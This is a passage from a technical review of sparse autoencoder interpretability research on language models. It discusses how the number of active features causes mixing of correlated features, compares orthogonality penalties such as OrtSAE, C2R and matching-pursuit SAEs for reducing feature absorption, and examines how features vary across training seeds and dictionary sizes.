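which is smallest at about 38 degrees.

| Input | Share of inputs | Error, true directions | Error, tilted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 20% | 0 | 0.38 |
| Feature 2 only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.03 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The tilted direction reduces the average error by more than three-quarters, but it no longer represents feature 1. When only feature 1 is present, the reconstruction is (0.62, 0.49), which includes a large amount of a feature that isn't there. If two active features were allowed, the true directions would give no error, so tilting could not reduce it.

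Researchers call it *hedging* when an SAE mixes correlated features because it lacks the capacity to represent them separately. The term comes from earlier work on dictionaries with too few features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard a low L0 as another cause of it.

They also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Let $A$ be the event that the SAE selects feature $i$ but leaves out feature $j$, although $j$ is present, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the features' values. Tilting direction $i$ slightly towards $j$ changes the average error at the rate

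$$-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

In the example this is −2 × 0.4 × 1, or −0.8. The rate is negative whenever $A$ can happen, so training moves away from the true dictionary even if it starts there.

The proof leaves out the SAE's offsets and accounts only for positive mixing, but the experiments also showed negative mixing. In a toy model with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. The directions for four of the features each gained a positive amount of the fifth when it was positively correlated with them, and a negative amount when it was negatively correlated. Without any correlation there was no mixing, although features still occurred together by chance. The offsets are a likely reason for the difference between the proof and the experiments, because a decoder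 with an offset can add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction. The other directions then only have to correct for how much more or less common than average the missing feature is when they are active.

Negative mixing could affect many features, since most topics in a text make most others less likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature whose direction contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with that direction would also push the model away from Harry Potter, and the opposite of a concept may not correspond to anything the model represents.

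They tested larger SAEs on a toy model with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Every direction in the trained SAE was a mixture. With an L0 of 18, some directions were mixtures but many were still correct. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature.

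Bal's synthetic network also suggests that a moderate excess of active features does little harm. The SAE found far more of the true features with 4 active than with 13, but even 4 was more than most inputs needed, since only about 1.1 true features were present on average.

### Finding the right L0 from the dictionary

In a real language model, nobody can count the true features on a token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking at the dictionary instead. If many directions have absorbed parts of the same correlated features, they should point in more similar directions. Their diagnostic is the mean absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ feature directions:

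$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Unlike coherence, this is an average. To see why mixing raises it, suppose the true features $f_i$ and a further feature $g$ are all perpendicular with length 1, and each learned direction contains an amount $\gamma_i$ of $g$:

$$d_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\; f_i + \gamma_i\, g$$

The cosine similarity of two such directions is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. If every direction contained 0.2 of $g$, every pair would have a similarity of 0.04, compared with 0 for the correct dictionary.

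In the 50-feature toy model, the diagnostic was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value. The minimum stayed near 11 when the 50 features were squeezed into 40 dimensions, so that they overlapped slightly. For SAEs with only 25 features, the minimum moved to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features are active on average. The right L0 therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as the model.

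Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on language models at a range of L0 values. For layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, the diagnostic had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range above that. In both models, the sharp rise began below an L0 of about 200.

They compared this with a test that doesn't use the angles between directions. For more than 100 classification tasks, they trained classifiers that could use only a few SAE features each. Accuracy was highest at about the same L0 of 200 in both models. Gao and colleagues' search for known distinctions in GPT-2 small also worked best at an intermediate L0.

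Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250. Most of the publicly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues' SAEs for the same layer recovered nearly all the loss with 40 or 80 active features. These SAEs had dictionaries half the size of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, so their ideal L0 may be lower, but we couldn't tell from a high faithfulness score whether they had mixed correlated features.

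### Is there a true number of active features?

The toy experiments show that a low L0 can make a correct dictionary look worse than an incorrect one. It is harder to tell whether this happens in a particular SAE, because the true L0 is well defined only when someone has specified the features in advance. A token about a goldfinch might involve one feature for "goldfinch", or separate features for "bird", "small" and "yellow". These descriptions have different L0s, and a language model might support both.

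There may also be no single L0 that suits every feature. With an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, most activation vectors had even smaller components along the feature directions than with an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing. But a separate group of components was very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some features and too low for others, because BatchTopK applies one threshold to all of them. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each feature, did much better on the classification tasks at high L0.

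A more basic limitation is that the diagnostic treats similarity between directions as a sign of error, which makes sense only if the true features are nearly perpendicular. If a model represents red and yellow foreheads with similar directions, a correct dictionary must contain that similarity, and an SAE could lower $c_{\text{dec}}$ by failing to learn one of them. Even random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions have a mean absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017, so we shouldn't expect the score to reach zero.

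Averaging over all pairs also makes the diagnostic insensitive to local problems. A dictionary of 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs, so a thousand pairs of exact duplicates would change the average by only two millionths. The diagnostic can therefore detect a component shared by thousands of directions, but not a few badly mixed features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge some of these limits. They say the diagnostic is better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than at finding the exact optimum, and they recommend combining it with classification tests where labelled data exist. Their LLM experiments covered only a few layers.

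In Park and colleagues' independent odd-passage test, the sparsest SAE had the most recognisable features. This seems to contradict the claim that a low L0 spoils features, but the test uses only the passages on which a feature is strongest. The tilted direction in the example above is strongest when both features are present, so its top passages would all share both concepts and the odd one out would be easy to spot. A small amount of an unrelated concept mixed into a feature would be even less likely to show. The test is therefore weak evidence that each feature tracks only one concept, though it is good evidence that people can recognise what a sparse feature's strongest passages have in common.

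Braun and colleagues' results fit the hedging account better. Within each type of SAE they trained on GPT-2 small, those with fewer live features generally had directions closer to their nearest neighbours. These were mostly the SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties, so a lower L0 may have caused the similarity, as Braun and colleagues suggested. At similar loss, the end-to-end SAEs had less similar directions than ordinary ones, despite a much lower L0. Training on the output may reduce the number of features the SAE needs to represent, and so lower the L0 at which hedging begins. It probably doesn't remove the incentive to mix features, because a mixed direction can also preserve the output better if the output depends on more features than the SAE can use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only SAEs trained on reconstruction.

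An L0 of 200 also has drawbacks. A person would have to read five times as many features per token as with an L0 of 40. Two hundred is also far more than the roughly 25 active features for which an ideal dictionary of this size could guarantee a unique code, although that guarantee covers the worst case.

An L0 that starts too high is easier to correct than one that starts too low. In the 50-feature toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, and the SAE still learned the true features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many features stayed wrong because the mixtures learned at low L0 were hard to undo. If the same is true of language models, it is safer to start training with too many active features than with too few.

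## Does making features more orthogonal help or harm?

Sparsity can conflict with orthogonality. Suppose a network represents any animal by a vector $a$ of length 1, and for a dog it adds a perpendicular vector $b$, also of length 1. A cat is then $a$ and a dog is $a + b$. At least three dictionaries can reconstruct both vectors exactly. In the table, each direction is scaled to length 1.

| Feature directions | Active features for a dog | Active features for another animal | L1 penalty for a dog | Cosine similarity |
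|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| $a$ and $a+b$ | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| $a+b$ and $a-b$ | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |

The dictionary $\{a, a+b\}$ never needs more than one active feature, so a sparsity penalty favours it even though its directions are only 45 degrees apart. But its "animal" feature is inactive on dogs, because the "dog" direction already contains $a$. This is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on cases that a more specific feature covers. Deleting the "animal" feature to test whether the network needs it would therefore not change the network's activations on dogs. Chanin and colleagues described the problem in 2024 and found it in hundreds of SAEs. In a typical case, a feature for words that start with E is active on all of them except "elephant", which has its own feature.

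Now let $a$ stand for "red" and $b$ for "square". Either can occur without the other, but an SAE may learn a direction $a+b$ for "red square", which lets it use one active feature instead of two when both occur. This merging of independent features into one learned feature is called feature composition. The geometry is the same as for absorption, but in absorption one feature implies the other, as "dog" implies "animal".

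All these dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so neither a reconstruction test nor a substitution test can detect absorption or composition. Orthogonality doesn't guarantee the right features either. In $\{a+b, a-b\}$, one feature is active on all animals, twice as strongly on dogs, and the other is active only on animals that are not dogs. This dictionary is just as orthogonal as $\{a, b\}$, and it uses fewer active features on average if most of the animals in the training data are dogs.

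### Penalising similar directions

The most direct remedy is to penalise an SAE for learning similar directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) do this in *OrtSAE*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference. They add a new term to the objective of a BatchTopK SAE:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k}\left(\max_{j \in C_k,\; j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\right)^2$$

The term squares each feature direction's cosine similarity to the most similar other direction in the same group $C_k$. It equals 0.5 for $\{a, a+b\}$ and 0 for $\{a, b\}$. Unlike the Explanation Neural Network's pull-away term, which compared the features' values across images, it compares only their directions. Because it uses the largest signed cosine similarity, it has little effect on the pairs of opposite directions that SAEs use for quantities that can be positive or negative.

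Comparing all pairs of 65,536 features would take about 2.1 billion comparisons per training step, so Korznikov and colleagues randomly divide the features into eight groups of 8,192 at every step and compare only features in the same group. This takes about 270 million comparisons. If the group size stays fixed, doubling the number of features only doubles the number of comparisons. Any two features share a group on about one step in eight. Applying the penalty on every fifth step, at five times the strength, worked about as well as applying it on every step and made training 11% slower than for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

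They also compared their method with Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, so that the smallest part has to learn general features. These are the results for layer 20 of two language models, with an L0 of 70:

| | Variance explained | Mean similarity to nearest feature | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 84.3% | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
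| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 76.9% | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka | 72.2% | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE | 76.2% | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

The penalty reduced faithfulness very little. Variance explained fell by 0.7 percentage points in both models. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 40, substituting the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.111, compared with 0.109 for BatchTopK. With an L0 of 70, the two increases differed by less than 0.001.

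The drop in absorption is the most convincing improvement, because the test measures when features fire, not the angles between them. Absorption fell by more than half in both models. The paper's headline figure is a 65% reduction at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where absorption fell by 0.17, which implies a drop from about 0.26 to 0.09. However, an appendix gives values of roughly 0.15 to 0.20, depending on the number of groups, for what seems to be the same layer and L0. From 0.26, that would be a reduction of only about a quarter to two-fifths. The Matryoshka SAEs also had much less absorption than OrtSAE even though their directions were more similar, so similarity can't be the only cause of absorption.

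The composition score comes from a second, smaller SAE that Korznikov and colleagues train on the feature directions themselves. It has a quarter as many features as the original dictionary and uses about four of its features to rebuild each direction. If the original dictionary contains "red", "square" and "red square", the second SAE can rebuild all three from two features. The score is the share of variance the second SAE explains, so lower is better. They report a 15% reduction at layer 12. But nearly perpendicular directions are hard to rebuild from a smaller shared set whatever they mean, and random directions would also get a low score. A penalty on similarity should therefore improve this score even if the features become no more meaningful.

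The claim of "9% more distinct features" has a similar weakness. Korznikov and colleagues matched each feature with the closest feature in the other dictionary and counted it as unique if their cosine similarity was below 0.2. They found that 9% of OrtSAE features had no counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary, while 1.5% of BatchTopK features had none in OrtSAE. But a random direction in Gemma's activation space would almost always count as unique too. Descriptions written by a language model predicted the activity of OrtSAE features about as well as that of BatchTopK features, which is reassuring, but this comparison used a random sample of features and did not test the unique ones separately.

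Some examples look like the dog case. One BatchTopK feature was active only on the word "Queen", and its direction was close to the sum of an OrtSAE direction for the word "Queen" and one for royal titles. Another, for "jaw", split into features for the word "jaw", for the mouth, and for the letters "aw". Korznikov and colleagues chose these from features that OrtSAE directions could approximate closely, so the examples don't show how often such a split is possible.

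The practical benefits were mixed. OrtSAE did better than BatchTopK at removing gender information from a classifier of professions, although at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B it scored only 0.322, compared with 0.308 for BatchTopK. Classifiers that used a few features were about equally accurate with either method. There was also no clear difference on the RAVEL intervention test, which is surprising because cleaner interventions are one of the main reasons to want orthogonal features.

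### Do perpendicular features make cleaner edits?

Miller and colleagues did find better interventions, in an experiment designed to test for them. Their theory, in which an edit disturbs the readings of similar features, limits the resulting error in the output. Suppose $k$ features are active, with independent values that have a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, and an edit raises one feature by $\delta$. The average squared distance between the intended and the actual output probabilities is then at most

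$$\frac{1}{2}\,\|A\|^2\,(d-1)\,\bar{\mu}\,(k\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean squared cosine similarity between their directions, and $\|A\|$ is the greatest effect that a change of length 1 in the features can have on the logits.

We learn little from this bound when the dictionary is large. By the argument behind the Welch bound, $(d-1)\bar{\mu}$ is at least $(d-m)/m$ for activation vectors with $m$ dimensions, which is about 27 for the 65,536 features and 2,304 dimensions in the paper's main experiment. The squared distance between two sets of probabilities is never more than 2, so the bound is informative only if the features have very weak effects on the logits. The bound is this loose because the theory adds up tiny disturbances to tens of thousands of inactive features, even though a TopK encoder would set nearly all of them to zero.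 The theory gives a reason to expect that less similarity helps, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

Miller and colleagues took a trained TopK SAE for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with 20 active features per token, and trained it further on mathematical questions. They added a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared dot products between feature directions, with $\lambda$ set to 0, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$. At each step the penalty covered only 1,024 randomly chosen features, so any given pair was penalized about once in 4,000 steps. They then fixed the feature directions, inserted the SAE permanently into the language model, and fine-tuned the model's attention weights and the SAE's encoder.

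On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the four resulting models did not differ significantly in accuracy. The researchers then identified 12 features for male first names and chose 30 GSM8K problems about men or boys whose names they could change. For each of the 3,960 combinations of problem, original name and new name, they switched off the feature for the original name and switched on the feature for the new one. The model used the new name in 62.2% of cases without the penalty, and this share rose with each increase in the penalty, reaching 74.9% at the strongest. Accuracy on the problems again did not change significantly. In another example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums, and the model called the man "Aquaman" and solved the problem correctly.

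The results are less favourable on two other measures. One is the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order after the edit (higher is better). The other is the divergence between the features used in the two answers (lower is better).

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Original tokens kept | Divergence in features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
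| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty gave slightly cleaner edits than no penalty, but the two weaker penalties made them worse. If interference simply fell with similarity, both measures should have improved steadily as the penalty increased. Miller and colleagues trained one SAE per setting on Gemma, and their confidence intervals reflect variation between examples but not between training runs, so chance in training could explain some of these differences. Tests that replaced one animal with another, and tests on a smaller Llama model, also generally favoured the strongest penalty. For animals, accuracy after an edit rose from 62.8% to 72.5%, but the share of cases in which the new animal appeared rose only slightly, from 90.6% to 93.4%.

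The model with the strongest penalty also used only about two-thirds as many features as the model with no penalty. Fewer directions are easier to keep apart, so the smaller dictionary may explain part of the benefit. Stable accuracy is also a fairly weak test of isolation, because the answer to a problem about letters or pizzas doesn't depend on who writes or eats them. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only features with no causal role in the answer.

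The fine-tuning gave Gemma's later layers a chance to adapt to the new feature directions, so the features describe an altered model and are weaker evidence about the original. The experiment shows that a model built around nearly perpendicular features can keep its mathematical ability and respond better to some edits, which is useful for building models that are easier to control. It doesn't show that the original Gemma stored names in those directions. Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged, and their penalty produced no gain on RAVEL. Running the name swaps in the original Gemma with penalised and unpenalised SAEs would show how much of the improvement depends on the fine-tuning.

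### Which features should be perpendicular?

A penalty on all pairs assumes that the network's own features are nearly perpendicular. Research on hierarchies suggests that only some pairs are. In 2024, Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch found that language models represent a specific concept as a general one plus an addition. For example, the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. The general concept and the addition tend to be perpendicular, like $a$ and $b$, so a penalty would push the SAE towards the right answer for this pair.

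The additions for different breeds, however, lie in a subspace with few dimensions, where they can't all be perpendicular. If 16 breeds share four dimensions, the Welch bound implies that at least one pair has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.45 or more. An SAE that avoided this overlap would have to leave out some breeds or represent them by directions that the network doesn't use.

Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. For instance, the days of the week form a circle in the activations of some language models, with neighbouring days next to each other. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold, a curve or surface along which the activation vector moves as the concept changes. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle around zero, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. A dictionary with one direction per day needs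 only one active feature at a time, but its directions overlap a lot. Four features could represent the same circle using two perpendicular axes, with one feature for each end of each axis because SAE features can't be negative. Most days would then need two active features, and none of the features would stand for a day.

A cosine penalty favours the axes, and a sparsity penalty favours the separate days. Neither is obviously the right description, since the network may use the position on the circle as a whole. The conflict gets worse for quantities with finer gradations. For example, with 36 evenly spaced directions on a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

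### Separating only the features that are active together

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weaker requirement called *conditional orthogonality*. Features are arranged in a hierarchy, and those on different levels must be orthogonal, but those on the same level can overlap. For example, the direction added to "dog" to represent "corgi" would have to be orthogonal to "dog", but it could overlap with the direction added for "greyhound".

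Their SAE, MP-SAE, has no penalty on similarity. It replaces the usual encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses features one at a time. It starts with the activation vector (minus an offset) as the remainder $r$, picks the direction $d_j$ with the largest dot product with $r$, and subtracts that feature's contribution:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (d_j \cdot r)\, d_j$$

The new remainder is perpendicular to $d_j$, so the next direction the encoder chooses has to explain something that $d_j$ could not. In the earlier bird example, the directions for red and yellow foreheads had a cosine similarity of 0.96. After the encoder subtracts "red forehead", the dot product of "yellow forehead" with the remainder is at most 28% of the remainder's length. This makes the encoder unlikely to choose one right after the other, but the dictionary can still contain both.

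This procedure doesn't rule out absorption. If the dictionary contains a direction for $a+b$, matching pursuit will choose it first for a dog, because no direction has a larger dot product with a vector than one that points the same way. Training determines whether the dictionary contains such a direction, so Costa and colleagues trained several types of SAE on synthetic data with 11 general concepts, three of which had three specific concepts each. In the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, the specific features absorbed the general ones. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels separate but made features on the same level point away from each other more than they should. MP-SAE recovered the relationships both between and within levels as long as the specific concepts were not too similar. When they were very similar, it also made mistakes, and eventually it preserved the separation between levels at the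 expense of the relationships within them. The comparison did not include an SAE with a cosine penalty.

On pretrained image models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active features. Its dictionary had more overlap than theirs, but the features it used together on an input overlapped less. This is direct evidence that a dictionary can contain many similar directions without much interference. The evidence comes mainly from images, and Costa and colleagues caution that their method may work poorly on other kinds of structure. MP-SAE also has to compare the unexplained remainder of the input with the whole dictionary each time it adds a feature, whereas an ordinary encoder compares the input with the dictionary only once.

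Overlap among active features also leaves a trace in the feature values. Leaving out the decoder's offset, and with directions of length 1, the squared length of the reconstruction is

$$\|\hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_i c_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} c_i c_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

If the active directions are perpendicular, the right-hand sum is zero, and the vector of feature values has the same length as the reconstruction. Lee and colleagues (2025) used this relationship to judge SAEs by comparing the length of the feature-value vector with the length of the input. Two copies of a feature, each at value 3, add a vector of length 6 to the reconstruction, but the length of their values is $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2}$, or about 4.24, so this comparison would reveal the duplication.

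The criterion can't detect absorption. For a dog, $\{a, b\}$ gives the values 1 and 1, and $\{a, a+b\}$ gives the values 0 and 1.41. Both lists have a length of 1.41, the same as the input, because the overlapping directions in the second set are never active at the same time. The lengths can also match despite interference if positive and negative overlaps cancel, and a poor reconstruction can make them differ even when all directions are perpendicular. The criterion is best used with a reconstruction score.

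### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

Another approach is to decide in advance which features can overlap. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives every feature in a TopK SAE its own small SAE with 16 or 64 subfeatures. Each small SAE works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and runs only when its parent feature is active, so a "corgi" subfeature can never be active while its parent "dog" is off. This rules out the basic form of absorption between a parent and its own subfeatures, although one top-level feature could still absorb another.

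Muchane and colleagues apply an orthogonality penalty to the top-level features but not to the subfeatures. The penalty pushes each feature's encoder weights to be perpendicular to the other features' directions, which is close to the condition Garg and colleagues derived for limiting interference. Two top-level directions can still be similar if the encoder can distinguish them.

On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the hierarchical SAEs had less absorption than ordinary SAEs and used more similar features for the same sentence in different languages. Of the eight strongest features in English and the eight strongest in French, an average of 8.4 appeared in only one language, compared with 9.8 for ordinary SAEs. The hierarchical SAEs also reconstructed the activations better, but this comparison favours them because they could use more features. Both types had 32 active top-level features per token,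 but each one in a hierarchical SAE could also activate one subfeature, for a total of up to 64.

The orthogonality penalty may have contributed little to these results. When Muchane and colleagues removed it in a smaller experiment on Gemma's token vectors, they saw no obvious change in how interpretable or hierarchical the features were. This suggests that the structure of the SAE mattered more than the angles between features, though they judged the features by reading examples rather than scoring them, and the result might differ for activation vectors. They kept the penalty because it reduced the number of dead features, whereas in Miller and colleagues' experiment the strongest penalty left more features unused.

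In the same experiment, the features had no coherent meaning unless the researchers first whitened the token vectors, which changes the angles between them. A penalty on ordinary cosine similarity, like those used in OrtSAE and in Miller and colleagues' SAEs, may therefore separate the wrong pairs of features, at least in the last layer.

### Less absorption by another route

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, trace absorption to the fact that SAEs calculate sparsity separately for each input. Their remedy is to add up each feature's activity over a batch of inputs in a different way. To see how it works, take a batch of nine other animals and one dog:

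| Feature directions | "Animal" values | "Dog" values | Sum of all values | Sum of the two lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 on all ten | 1 on the dog | 11 | $\sqrt{10} + 1 = 4.16$ |
| $a$ and $a+b$ | 1 on nine | 1.41 on the dog | 10.41 | $3 + 1.41 = 4.41$ |

The L1 penalty depends on the sum of all values, so absorption lowers it. The last column treats each feature's values over the batch as a vector and adds the lengths of the two vectors. By this measure, $\{a, b\}$ is better, because including the dog in the "animal" feature, which is already active on nine inputs, increases the length of that feature's vector only from 3 to 3.16.

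In this example, the measure favours $\{a, b\}$ only if dogs make up less than half of the animals; if they make up more than half, it favours absorption too. Jin and colleagues prove a more general result with a similar condition, which they found held for 88% of 4,555 pairs of features involved in absorption.

Applying this measure to every pair would push unrelated features to merge. The C2R penalty therefore compares each of the $n$ features only with its nearest neighbour $j^*(i)$, and weights the result by their similarity:

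$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\,\left(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_{j^*(i)}\|\right)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the list of feature $i$'s values over the batch, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative. Training can lower this penalty by moving activity from one feature to the other or by making their directions less similar. C2R is therefore partly an orthogonality penalty, but it pushes harder on more active features, whereas OrtSAE's penalty does not depend on activity.

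On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 between 60 and 120, BatchTopK SAEs trained with C2R had less absorption than OrtSAE and less *splitting*, in which a concept such as mathematics breaks into separate features for algebra, geometry and so on. Their faithfulness and RAVEL scores were about the same as without the penalty. Matryoshka SAEs again had the least absorption but were less faithful.

Jin and colleagues also report that C2R had the best composition score, slightly ahead of OrtSAE. This score is the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour, which Korznikov and colleagues reported as a measure of orthogonality. C2R and OrtSAE both train the SAE to reduce this similarity, so a low score shows that training worked but is only weak evidence that the features have stopped merging independent concepts. For the same reason, a cosine penalty could spoil Chanin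 and Garriga-Alonso's method of finding the right L0, which relies on similar directions as a symptom of mixed features.

In another experiment by Jin and colleagues, removing either the similarity weighting or the restriction to nearest neighbours sharply reduced absorption, but it also worsened reconstruction and made the feature directions more similar. Together with the Matryoshka results, this shows that the dictionary with the least similar directions doesn't necessarily have the least absorption. Researchers who want to reduce absorption should therefore measure it directly.

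Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress features that are distinct but point in similar directions. The features for red and yellow foreheads are an example, since their similarity gives them a weight of 0.92 out of 1. The pull-away term from the Explanation Neural Network would not penalize them, but it would encourage absorption. It penalizes $\{a, b\}$, where "animal" and "dog" are both active on every dog, but not $\{a, a+b\}$, where the two are never active together.

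## Do features that score well on all three explain the model better?

If faithfulness, sparsity and orthogonality determined a single set of features, an SAE trained twice on the same data should find the same features each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of TopK SAEs. They trained both SAEs in each pair on the same activation vectors in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

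Features have no fixed order in a dictionary, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the feature directions and once on the encoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

The two SAEs for an MLP block of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features. The two for Llama 3 8B, which had about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

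In an automated test of interpretability, features that recurred in more SAEs scored higher on average, but some unmatched features also scored well. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It scored 0.87 out of 1, although its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore leaves out interpretable features that another run would have found.

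### Which features come back?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the dictionaries did, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also trained other types of SAE on the same layer:

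| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

With about 60 active features, the L1 SAE was the least faithful of the three types but by far the most repeatable. Allowing more active features in a TopK SAE made it more faithful and less repeatable. More training made features more stable, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

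Deleting stable features also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned fragments of words more often (39% used the term "substring", compared with 11% for stable features).

A synthetic example suggests why some features vary between training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a direction learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run learned different directions that covered roughly the same plane. In GPT-2, the unstable features also lay in a smaller part of activation space that was similar from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues say this doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

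Features that recur across training runs can still be wrong, because an L0 that is too low pushes every run towards mixed features, and different runs could produce the same mixtures.

Features that are closer to orthogonal aren't necessarily more stable either. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) measured each feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They expected isolated features to be the most stable but found the opposite. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M with 64 active features, a randomly chosen stable feature had closer neighbours than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time.

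Crowding could have produced accidental matches, because features needed a cosine similarity of only 0.7 to match. The directions for "animal" and "dog" in the earlier absorption example had a similarity of 0.71, so they would count as the same feature. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features were active. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90, and agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so most matches seem genuine. None of these SAEs had a penalty on similar directions, so the result doesn't show that such a penalty makes features less repeatable. Training OrtSAE with several seeds would test whether it does.

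### What survives in a larger dictionary?

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied this by "stitching" SAEs, adding one feature at a time from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the change in squared error. If the error falls, the feature adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

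On GPT-2, features generally lowered the error if their similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new, representing concepts that an SAE half its size had missed altogether. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure".

Other features in the larger SAEs seemed to combine several features from the smaller ones. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. OrtSAE's composition score is based on this method. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions,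 so the parts left out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits their task.

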